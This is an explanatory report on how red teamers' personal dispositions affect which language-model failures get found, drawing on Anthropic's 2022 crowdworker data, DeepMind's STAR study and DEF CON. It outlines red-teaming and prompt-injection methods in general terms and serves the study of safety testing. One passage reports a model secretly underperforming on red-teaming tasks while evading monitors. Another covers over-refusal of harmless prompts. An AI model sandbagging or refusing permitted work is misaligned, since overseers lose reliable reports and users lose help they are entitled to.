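# How red teamers' personal dispositions shape which AI model failures they find

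## How a red teamer's disposition can affect what is found

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its failures. In AI, a person usually tries to get a language model, or a product built on one, to do something its developer does not want, such as help with a weapon, write racist abuse or leak a confidential file. The developer can then use the findings to retrain the model, add filters or decide whether to release it.

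The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation also made the Soviet side red in its Cold War simulations for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

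In military and computer security red teaming, the tester plays a particular enemy. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) treat this imitation as the defining feature of red teaming and complain that AI red teams rarely do it properly. A tester who imitates a known attacker takes targets from that attacker's aims, but one with an open brief to "find problems" has to choose them, and personal taste can influence that choice.

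Developers recruit red teamers from their own staff, contracted firms, outside specialists and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). Some also run bug bounties, which pay anyone who finds a specified kind of flaw; Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports hundreds of participants in its bounty. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models before release, and Anthropic found that giving them deeper access, including versions of a model without any protections, led to more sophisticated discoveries. AI models now write attacks as well. The meaning of the job also varies by employer. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at contracted firms described simulating attacks to detect technical risks, while technology companies' own employees described more interpretive work, assessing a system's responses and the human factors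 around them.

### What counts as a failure

Someone has to judge whether an output is a failure, often by a vague rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that studies of attacks on AI models seldom define the behaviour they are trying to elicit. They re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that another research team had written to break AI companies' usage policies. Ten concerned political activities. They judged that complying with one of the ten would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly harmless. The original study had reported attack success rates above 80% in that category and presented them as a sign of weak safeguards.

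Failures also differ in kind and severity, which leaves the tester a good deal of discretion. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for the data company Scale AI, counts a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure too, and advises teams to agree on what is a violation before testing starts. Some jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others unlock a wide range of dangerous output. Anthropic notes that developers have no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks.

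### Why a high success rate can go with poor coverage

Attack success rate and coverage both measure how a red-teaming exercise went. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as producing a failure. Coverage is the share of a model's possible failures, or kinds of failure, that the exercise finds. A tester who makes a hundred attempts at one kind of failure and succeeds ninety times has a success rate of 90%, but may have covered only one kind out of dozens. Attempts are easy to count, but coverage has to be estimated because nobody has a full list of a model's possible failures, so summaries report the success rate.

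A tester with a higher success rate can still find a narrower range of attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which language models attacked the same deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite achieved full exploitation in 85% of its runs, but it favoured web attacks and never reused a stolen credential, so it could miss any route that passed from one service to another. GPT-4o-mini achieved full exploitation in 56% of its runs but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Someone choosing a tester by success rate would pick Flash-Lite and might never learn about most of those paths. The experiment tested programs breaking into a network, not human character, but the distinction between success rate and variety would apply to people too.

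Persistence makes the success rate even harder to interpret. Suppose a forbidden request works one time in a hundred. If the scoring rule allows a single try, the request will almost always be recorded as safe. If the rule allows 392 tries and counts any success, as one method that Chouldechova and colleagues examined did in effect, the same request to the same model will be recorded as a failure about 98% of the time.

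### Disposition and what resembles it

Four dispositions, or lasting personal tendencies, could plausibly matter in red teaming. Desensitization is a weaker emotional response to disturbing material after repeated exposure. It is unusual among the four because the job itself can cause it. Majumdar and colleagues note that harmful content and adversarial thinking can hurt testers psychologically, and Sinha and colleagues liken the risk to that faced by content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms. Domain taste is a preference for some subjects over others. For example, one tester may drift towards chemistry and another towards medical advice or sexual content. Ideology is a person's political and moral beliefs. Adversarial temperament is the enjoyment of outwitting a defended system for its own sake.

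Most of the available studies measure something else that also steers testers.

Demographic identity is the easiest to record, since a form can ask for age, gender, ethnicity or religion. It may correlate with what a person notices, but two women of the same age and faith can have opposite politics and very different tolerance for violent text. Expertise is what a person knows how to do. A virologist spots a dangerous detail in a laboratory protocol because she knows virology, whether or not she enjoys looking for it. According to Majumdar and colleagues, most company employees who red team have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Those gaps would leave failures unfound however curious the staff were or however well they tolerated disturbing material. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, from July 2023, describes a similar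 lack of knowledge. The company's earlier published work had used crowdworkers, but national-security risks called for specialists.

Incentives are the rewards attached to a finding. A tester may spend a month on biological-weapons safeguards only because there is a bounty for breaking them. Instructions specify what testers should attempt, and if they are strict enough, they can override testers' preferences entirely.

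Disposition is the difference that remains between two testers who have the same knowledge, pay and brief. To show that it matters, a study would have to measure the trait itself and hold those other factors steady, which is hard because traits and circumstances are correlated in real people. For example, someone who likes chemistry reads about it and becomes an expert. Political belief varies with age and religion, and people who love attacking things are presumably the ones who enter attack competitions.

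### Four steps from failure to record

A flaw in a model does its developer no good until it reaches a record that someone can act on. It has to pass four steps:

1. Trying: a tester attempts the topic on which the failure lies.
2. Eliciting: the tester gets the model to produce it.
3. Recognising: the tester, or a separate rater who judges the output, sees that it is a failure.
4. Reporting: that person writes it down and sends it in.

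The chance that a given failure enters the record is the product of four probabilities:

P(recorded) = P(tries) × P(elicits, given tries) × P(recognises, given elicits) × P(reports, given recognises)

Each term after the first counts only the cases that got through the step before. The multiplication follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it does not require the steps to be independent of one another. It requires only that no failure skips a step. (A tester who stumbles on a failure while looking for something else counts here as having tried the topic, by accident.)

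This example uses two invented testers, A and B, and one failure that a model really has. The numbers are the chances for a single working session.

| Tester | Tries | Elicits | Recognises | Reports | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| B, who rarely tries the topic | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.016 |
| B with twice the skill | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.032 |
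| B under orders to test the topic | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
| A, half as likely to recognise the failure | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.081 |

Over a thousand sessions, A records the failure about 162 times and B about 16 times. When they try the topic, both succeed 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), so a manager comparing their success rates would think them interchangeable. Doubling B's skill through training still leaves B far behind A, but simply instructing B to test the topic puts B ahead of A if A is left to choose freely.

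Domain taste would mainly affect what a tester tries, as in this example. Through years of practice, it might also make the tester better at eliciting failures, though by then the tester has expertise as well as taste.

Desensitization could make a tester more likely to try a gruesome topic but less likely to recognise a failure. A hardened tester may be more willing to stay with the topic, but may also need to see something worse before calling an output a failure. Suppose hardening turned the squeamish B into the A of the table's last row. That tester would overlook 55% of the failures elicited, up from 10%, but still record five times as many as before. If willingness rose less or judgment declined more, the tester could record fewer failures than before. Whether desensitization helps overall depends on the size of the two effects, which can't be settled by reasoning alone.

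Ideology could also affect both what a red teamer tries and what they recognise as a failure, and the two effects would probably compound. A person who thinks a certain kind of insult is trivial has little reason to look for it or to flag it when it turns up. If this halves both chances, they will record about a quarter as many cases. A person who thinks the insult is grave would err the other way, perhaps flagging outputs that most people would pass.

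An adversarial temperament should help most with eliciting failures, since someone who enjoys the contest will keep trying after dozens of failed attempts. It may do harm at the other steps. Majumdar and colleagues object to red teaming that aims to collect as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible. A tester with that aim could well overlook failures that take no cleverness to find, such as poor advice to an ordinary user or the refusal of a harmless request. Such a tester might also find reports tedious to write, though this is a guess.

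### What an empty record is worth

The same arithmetic applies to sessions that find nothing. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) stresses that a measured harm rate always depends on how testers elicit failures, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample, as well as on the model. She then calculates how much a clean result should change the odds that a model is dangerous. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial finds a failure if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. Then n independent trials that find nothing multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. When this factor is near 1, the clean result barely changes those odds.

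If a model of acceptable risk gives way half as often as a dangerous one when A and B try to break it, then q₁ is 0.162 and q₀ is 0.081 for A. By Kaur's formula, eight sessions that find no failure are then enough to halve the odds that the model is dangerous. For B, q₁ is 0.0162 and q₀ is 0.0081, so halving the odds takes about 85 such sessions. A team of people like B can therefore report no failures for months on a topic it has barely tested. Kaur's formula also shows why a high success rate does not solve this problem. If a method breaks both safe and dangerous models nine times in ten, q₁ equals q₀, and its results cannot be used to distinguish them.

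### How much of the work AI models now do

Automated red teaming, in which an AI model writes the attacks, has improved quickly. The methods OpenAI described in 2024 mostly repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that did not work. In July 2026 the company announced an attacking model trained against a set of defending models and rewarded for each valid failure. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares this model with human red teamers on prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in web pages, emails or files that a model will read. The automated attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. In October 2026 Anthropic reported testing an automated system against the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Across eight bounty questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and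 tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

These large margins concern eliciting. In both comparisons, people had fixed the scenarios or questions beforehand, so neither the humans nor the machines had to decide what was worth attacking. People still largely make that decision and do much of the judging. OpenAI's staff built the scenarios and specified what would count as a successful attack, and the company says human and third-party red teaming will continue alongside automated red teaming. Oathout and colleagues want cyber experts to judge whether a model's code is dangerous. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), human testers write personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people, and an AI model turns them into attacks. The testers can therefore bring their preferences for some topics into the exercise without writing any attacks themselves.

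Automated red teamers may also have leanings. Kovacs (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that one of OpenAI's models had underperformed on safety research, including red teaming, without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Such a tester is unlikely to elicit failures, and its clean reports look the same as those of a tester who tried hard.

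## What Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers chose to test

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make its language models misbehave. It left most of the choices to them, so they had far more say over the subject than testers who work on a bounty question or a fixed scenario. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise, and Anthropic published the resulting dataset of 38,961 attacks. If domain taste affects what red teamers find, the effect could appear in these attacks.

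The models are long obsolete, but the record of how the crowdworkers behaved remains useful. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* reuses 995 prompts of this kind as a benchmark, with results for 81 models, and lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones.

### An open brief

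Most of the workers (307) came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork. Each chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack. At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end of each, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A task consisted of five conversations, typically on different topics, after which the worker could stop or take another task.

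Anthropic connected workers at random to one of twelve models, without telling them which. The models came in three sizes, each in four versions: a plain language model, one with a prompt full of examples of good behaviour, and two that relied on a separate scoring model trained on the workers' choices between replies. One used the scores to keep only the two least harmful of 16 draft replies. Anthropic trained the other to produce replies that score well, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

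Anthropic deliberately did not define harm. It gave workers a brief list of example topics but required none of them, and it asked workers to be creative and avoid obvious profanity. To protect them, it also encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. A worker who found self-harm hard to read about could skip the topic entirely, so personal tolerance could affect which topics workers tested.

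### About fifty people made most of the attacks

Roughly 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers. That works out at some 620 attacks each, against about 28 for each of the other 274. One way to express the concentration is to ask how many equally busy workers would produce it. The answer is one divided by the sum of everyone's squared share of the attacks:

N = 1 / (50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073²) ≈ 77

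The true figure is probably lower, since some of the 50 must have contributed more than others. Although 324 people took part, the dataset effectively reflects the habits of fewer than 80.

With numbers like these, one person's preference for a subject can change the totals. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information. Two of the 50 busiest workers, at that group's average output, could have produced all 916, though nothing in the study suggests they did.

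The workers also differed a lot in how much harm they elicited. To estimate this, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts how bad the assistant's worst reply in a conversation will be:

harmfulness = effect of the AI model + effect of the stated plan + effect of the platform + effect of the worker + noise

The worker effect is the amount each worker consistently adds or subtracts after accounting for the other terms. Some workers were particularly effective and others were not.

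Differences in workers' success could come from their taste in subjects rather than their skill. Requests for advice on committing violence succeeded more often than attempts to elicit offensive language, so a worker who preferred violent subjects would look more effective than an equally skilled colleague who preferred insults. Controlling for how harmful a worker's stated plan sounds removes some of this difference, but two plans that sound equally harmful may not be equally easy to carry out.

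Anthropic trained its harm-scoring model on workers' choices during the 17,739 attacks on a single model, the largest one with the good-behaviour prompt. If the busy workers made most of those attacks, as they did in the whole dataset, the harm scores, too, largely reflect what a few dozen people thought was harmful.

### Which subjects the crowd preferred

Reviewers from Upwork labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks, with up to two labels for each from a list of 20. The five commonest were:

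- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were much less common.

One would expect roughly this pattern if red teamers avoided subjects that upset them, but also if they followed instructions, since a request for obnoxious and offensive output leads straight to slurs and bullying. The reviewers may have added to the pattern, because they could preview a transcript and skip it. If they skipped the most disturbing transcripts more often, the labels would understate how many there were.

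Totals can't show what each worker preferred to attack. If a tenth of all attacks concern theft, every worker may have spent a tenth of their time on it, or a tenth of the workers may have attempted nothing else. Losing a few people from the team would be risky only in the second case.

The subjects testers chose most often were not always the ones where the models were weakest. Among the five most common labels, attacks aimed at non-violent unethical behaviour had a relatively high success rate, perhaps because they were subtler. A small group of attacks sought misinformation in clever ways, and in a September 2022 memo on the study, Anthropic noted that testers rated misinformation attacks as more successful than those about digital piracy. "Other" was also a common label, which Ganguli and colleagues take as a sign that no fixed list of harms is likely to be complete. This is a good reason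 to let at least some testers follow unusual interests.

Testers' choices can also affect models later trained on their conversations. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a related dataset that Anthropic built for training assistants, partly from crowdworkers' red-teaming conversations. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming part, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the part about ordinary help. The auditors then trained three small models on the data. One, based on GPT-2, refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

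To test whether identity terms caused the refusals, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms and retrained the models. On a standard test, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for the GPT-2 model and from 26% to 21% for another, but rose from 16% to 17% for the third. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that when testers concentrate on certain groups, a model trained on their work can learn to treat any mention of those groups as a warning sign.

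### How far people agreed on success

Three reviewers also rated each of the 1,000 sampled attacks for success, on the same scale that the attacker had used. Ganguli and colleagues summarised the agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which measures how often raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P₀ is how often two ratings of the same transcript match. Pₑ is how often they would match if raters assigned scores at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

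| Who rated | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.55 |

Some of the disagreement on the full scale is about degree, since Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a mismatch as a 0 and a 4. But kappa is not high for the yes-or-no ratings either, at 0.49. Attackers called about 35% of their attacks successful. If all raters said yes at that rate, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) would be 0.35² + 0.65², or about 0.55, and the observed agreement (P₀) would be about 0.77. Two people reading the same conversation would then disagree nearly one time in four about whether the attack had worked.

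Kappa does not show why the raters disagree. Some may have a higher threshold, so an output has to be worse before they call it a failure, while others may have lower sensitivity and be worse at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. Kappa rises slightly when the attacker's rating is left out, which suggests that attackers saw their own work a little differently from the other raters, probably because they knew what they had been trying to do.

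*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers also often disagreed with each other, choosing the same reply out of two only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That figure covers ordinary helpfulness conversations as well as red teaming.

### What the crowd missed

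Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the training data had included Python. Through informal testing, Anthropic's staff had also found successful types of attack that appear nowhere in the crowd's data.

Nobody in the crowd tried malicious code, so that gap arose in choosing what to test. The staff also found a method that could have been used on many of the subjects the crowd did try, and there the crowd fell short in eliciting failures. The crowd closed neither gap in nearly 39,000 attacks. For code, Kaur's formula gives a multiplier of exactly 1, however many attacks the crowd made on other subjects.

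Perhaps few of the workers were interested in programming. Anthropic's title for the task, "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", may also have kept them from thinking of code, since a program is not obviously something an assistant says. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they could have mentioned code in the instructions, which they kept loose to encourage creativity. They were unsure how much guidance to give.

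A lack of expertise may explain the gap just as well. Someone who can't program is unlikely to ask for a malicious program or to know whether the one the model supplied would run. Ganguli and colleagues also worried that workers who asked for help with, for example, bombs or illegal drugs might not know enough chemistry to judge the answers.

### Pay, invitations and hints

Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour. Some responded by writing a template with blanks and resubmitting it with a word or two changed. Anthropic's map of the attacks has a cluster for offensive terms that start with a given letter. Someone who saw hundreds of such attacks under one worker's name might infer that the worker liked insults, when the worker may simply have wanted to finish quickly.

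Piece rates may also help explain the concentration. Bai and colleagues describe a group of about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk, who were paid piece rates, and half from Upwork, who were paid hourly. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly data. This comparison is only suggestive, because the platforms attract different people and the data again include ordinary helpfulness conversations. Anthropic also pushed somewhat against this concentration by generally discouraging repetition, and Bai and colleagues thought experienced workers might have drifted towards more esoteric conversations as a result.

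Anthropic also influenced who got the work. It regularly sent high-priority tasks to the select group. It had chosen the group's Mechanical Turk members from its most prolific workers, based on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. Other workers received tasks, mainly red teaming, less regularly. If many of the 50 busiest attackers belonged to the select group, they produced so much partly because Anthropic sent them tasks more regularly.

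Early success may have kept people going. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) analyses a similar exercise with older chatbots. Workers who went on to do more tasks were better than others at eliciting unsafe replies in their first task, and they improved further with practice. This could reflect an adversarial temperament, since people who enjoy beating a system should come back for more, but it is equally consistent with people finding the task easy and therefore worth their time.

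When the organisers rewrote the instructions to discourage obvious profanity, the odds that a worker's message was unsafe fell by about 30%. The odds that outside raters judged the chatbot's reply unsafe rose by about 20%, while the odds that the workers did so doubled. The new instructions seem to have changed how workers attacked and, to some extent, what they counted as a failure.

Anthropic's example topics could have had a comparable effect, since a worker short of ideas would probably start with the topics on the screen. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) rewrote five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, to name different kinds of harm, and gave them to an AI attacker. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change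 in the model under attack. This is only indirect evidence about Anthropic's crowd, because the study used an AI attacker and measured success rather than choice of topic. *STAR* (2024) offers more direct evidence, since its red teamers were human and their most common topics were the ones its instructions had targeted.

### Why the study cannot isolate disposition

Nobody measured the workers' dispositions. Anthropic ran a demographic survey, which 115 of the 324 workers completed. Of these, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. Because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not link anyone's answers to their attacks. Linking them would have shown how attacks varied with identity, not with taste, tolerance or belief.

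Anthropic also asked the reviewers how the work made them feel, which comes closer to measuring tolerance. The average rating for "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. But that average comes from 49 anonymous responses from a pool of 15 people, none of whom wrote attacks for that task. Anthropic sent the survey only after a reviewer had completed ten tasks, so anyone who found the material unbearable had probably left by then.

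Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the unusually prolific and unusually effective workers had distorted their main results, which compare the twelve models, and found that they had not. After they adjusted for each worker's average effect, the RLHF models still became harder to attack as they grew larger, and the other versions still showed no clear trend with size. This supports the comparison between models, but it doesn't show how wide a range of attacks the crowd tried, because no adjustment can account for attacks that nobody made. If the data contained no attempts to get malicious code, for example, a model that would readily write it and a model that would always refuse would look equally safe on that subject.

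The published data might still show whether individual workers had consistent tastes in what to attack. Anthropic identified the worker behind each attack by an arbitrary number and included the platform, the transcript and the worker's description of the plan, but no demographic information. The reviewers' labels cover only about three attacks per worker, too few for a profile, but a researcher could sort all the transcripts by subject and test whether a worker's earlier choices predict the later ones better than another worker's choices do. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis. Chehbouni and colleagues write that the severity of requests varied greatly with the crowdworker, from silly questions about alphabet soup to violent crime, but the related dataset they audited has no worker numbers, so they could not tell whether a mild request came from a worker who was usually mild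 or one who was usually harsh.

A positive result would show that workers had lasting preferences, but not whether those preferences came from taste, knowledge of the subject or a template that paid well. Discarding the template attacks would help test the last explanation. Comparing piece-rate workers with hourly ones would also help, but Upwork supplied only 17 people, too few for that comparison.

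## Testers matched to the group under attack

Anthropic's 2022 data can't show whether its workers found more failures when a harm concerned their own group. There is some reason to expect that they would, since someone who has lived with a stereotype knows the forms it takes and may recognise it where others wouldn't. A developer who believes this should assign testers or raters to harms that concern their own group, a practice called demographic matching.

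In *STAR*, Laura Weidinger, John Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried matching both red teamers and raters to the group under attack. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a language model, and 286 people, most of whom had also red teamed, rated the results. All of them lived in the United States. The organisers paid them for their time, so unlike Anthropic's workers, who were paid per task, they gained nothing by rushing. Their conversations averaged about 16 turns.

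### What the instructions decided

Anthropic had let its workers attack almost anything. Weidinger and colleagues used parameterised instructions, which assign each tester a combination of settings in place of free choice. A program filled in a template at random with up to five of them:

- the rule to break, such as a ban on promoting hatred
- how adversarial to be
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking something up
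- a topic, which the tester could choose freely
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target

The target could be a race, a gender or a combination such as Black women. Members of the targeted group (the in-group) carried out half of the attacks on it, and outsiders (the out-group) did the rest.

These instructions require every tester to try the assigned rule and group, so personal taste affects little beyond the choice of topic. The study can therefore show whether group members are better at eliciting and recognising failures, but not whether they would think of attacks that outsiders overlook if they worked without instructions.

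The attacks were spread evenly over most of the groups. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the organisers could not recruit as many of them as planned and normally let only members of a group rate attacks on it. Strict matching therefore prevents a developer from fully testing for harms to a group if it can't recruit enough members of that group.

Random assignment also revealed that the model's behaviour towards combinations of race and gender was not simply the sum of its behaviour towards each. For instance, it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A crowd choosing its own targets would probably have missed this, because few crowds would attack every combination often enough to detect it. However, Weidinger and colleagues thought five settings were about as many as a person could keep in mind, and they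 warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such instructions.

### Members attacked no better but flagged more hate speech

In the first two rows of this table, "in-group" and "out-group" describe the attacker. In the last two they describe the rater.

| Outcome | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attack broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
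| Rater saw a hate speech violation | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Rater saw a stereotype violation | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if membership made no difference. The gap in attack success between members and outsiders was not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real difference. If the researchers used an ordinary two-sided test, the margin of error can be calculated from the p-value. For the assigned rule, a p-value of 0.30 means that the 3-point gap is about 1.04 standard errors, so the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the members' advantage then runs from about −9 to +3 points. For any rule, the same calculation gives about −1 to +13. So members were at best slightly better at the task they were given, but they may have been a good deal better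 at producing violations of any rule.

Even that could be a difference in judgment. In *STAR*'s procedure, raters considered only the assigned rule, while red teamers also reported whether the model had broken any other. If the figures for breaking any rule rely on those reports, group members may have noticed more violations without causing more.

Under the hate speech rule, group members saw violations 1.22 times as often as outsiders (50% versus 41%), so the choice of rater alone could raise the number of recorded failures by about a fifth. Under the stereotypes rule, the ratio was only 1.07. However, Weidinger and colleagues do not test whether the nine-point gap for hate speech differs from the three-point gap for stereotypes, and the six-point difference could well be chance.

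The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the two rules combined. Members saw violations in 45% of cases, but the rate for outsiders is 30% in the text, 39% in the main table and 38% in an appendix. Outsiders saw violations about 41% of the time under each rule, and a combined rate can't be lower than both of the rates that make it up. The 30% is therefore probably a misprint, and even 39% is a little low. The true gap between members and outsiders is likely to be four to seven points, rather than the fifteen implied by the text.

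Members and outsiders also rated mostly different conversations. Members alone rated 59% of the relevant conversations, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both groups rated 17%. If the conversations that went to members were worse, some of the gap would come from the conversations rather than the raters.

### Noticing more or objecting sooner

A higher flag rate doesn't establish Weidinger and colleagues' conclusion that matching makes ratings more sensitive, because it can also come from a lower threshold for flagging. Suppose 45 of 100 conversations break the rule, and an outsider flags 36 of those and 5 harmless ones, 41 in total. If a member of the targeted group flags 50, they might have caught all 45 violations and flagged the same 5 harmless conversations, which would show greater sensitivity. But they might also have caught 38 violations and flagged 12 harmless conversations, which would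 mostly reflect a lower threshold.

Determining whether group members find real failures or flag too much requires a standard for what counts as a failure, and it's unclear whose judgment should set it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that affected communities have the more legitimate view of what offends them. Accepting this makes members right by definition, so no experiment could show that they flag too much.

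The raters' written explanations are better evidence that members of the targeted group notice different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user made a prejudiced statement and the model didn't challenge it, and more likely to treat a refusal or disclaimer as a sign that no rule had been broken. If members differed only in having a lower threshold for objecting, they would have flagged more of everything.

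Larger datasets show that members of a targeted group don't always judge more strictly than outsiders. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed 135,556 labels that 8,472 people gave to social media posts. For each of 29 characteristics, such as a religion or an age group, they compared raters who shared it with a post's target to raters who didn't. The ratings differed significantly for 16 characteristics. Members saw more hate than outsiders for ten of these and less for six. Most of the differences were mild, but some, including those for transgender people, were large. Both sets of raters judged the same posts, so the posts can't explain the differences. But Giorgi and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so they couldn't separate threshold from sensitivity either.

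Group membership can also be too broad a criterion for choosing testers. In *DisaBench*, a Microsoft study by Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), four people with experience of different disabilities, including the authors, judged chatbot replies. Each of 525 replies went to two of the four, who disagreed on 143. Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.31, and was 0.09, barely better than chance, on whether a reply was pitying. Each rater reportedly gave the highest scores to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. But the four ranked the kinds of harm almost identically (correlation 0.99), so this effect can't have been strong.

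A fifth person, who had red-teaming expertise but no experience of disability, settled the 143 disputes by calling 57 of the replies harmful and 86 safe. Kim, Tanase and Mallon take this as a sign that outsiders miss subtle harms. But the lean toward "safe" is mild, given that one of the two raters had already called each of these replies safe, and it comes from one person, who may simply have had a high threshold for calling a reply harmful.

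### A third person for large disagreements

*STAR* uses arbitration when raters disagree. Two raters each judged whether the model had broken a rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their choice. If their answers were two or more steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and reasons. The organisers kept all three ratings and matched the arbitrator, like the raters, to the targeted group.

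The explanations show that many disputes had little to do with identity. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story can promote a stereotype and whether the model is to blame when a tester tricks it. Better instructions could settle such questions. Disagreements that remain after that are more likely to reflect the raters' own values or experience, although nobody measured either.

Arbitrators usually accepted part of each rater's argument. In one case, a chatbot had acknowledged a user's account of racism from a white woman and added that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator agreed that the chatbot would have done better not to single out white women, but decided that it was responding to what the user said and had not spread a stereotype.

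Some important disagreements never go to arbitration. If one rater answers "probably broken" and the other "probably not broken", they disagree, but their answers are only one step apart, so nobody arbitrates. Arbitrators also have their own thresholds for what counts as broken. Weidinger and colleagues show that arbitrators reasoned carefully, which is somewhat reassuring, but they don't show that another arbitrator would have reached the same verdict.

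### Why three exercises had such different topics

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with those of Anthropic's crowd and of the public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each and added a set that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged as undesirable. Software placed similar conversations near each other on a map and divided the map into 20 clusters, which the researchers then named. These are six of them:

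| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and account security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 359 | 1 | 70 |
| Gender and race bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Images and software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

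The instructions explain much of why hackers talked more about passwords and crowdworkers more about crime. *STAR* describes the DEF CON instructions as fairly open-ended, but the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 set challenges. One of them, getting a model to do mathematics wrongly, drew 9.5% of all DEF CON conversations, and the mathematics cluster holds 9.2% of the DEF CON sample. Two challenges about information security drew 11.4%, close to the 12.3% in the password cluster. The match between challenges and clusters is a guess, but being told to attack network security is enough to explain why testers talked about passwords, whatever their personal tastes.

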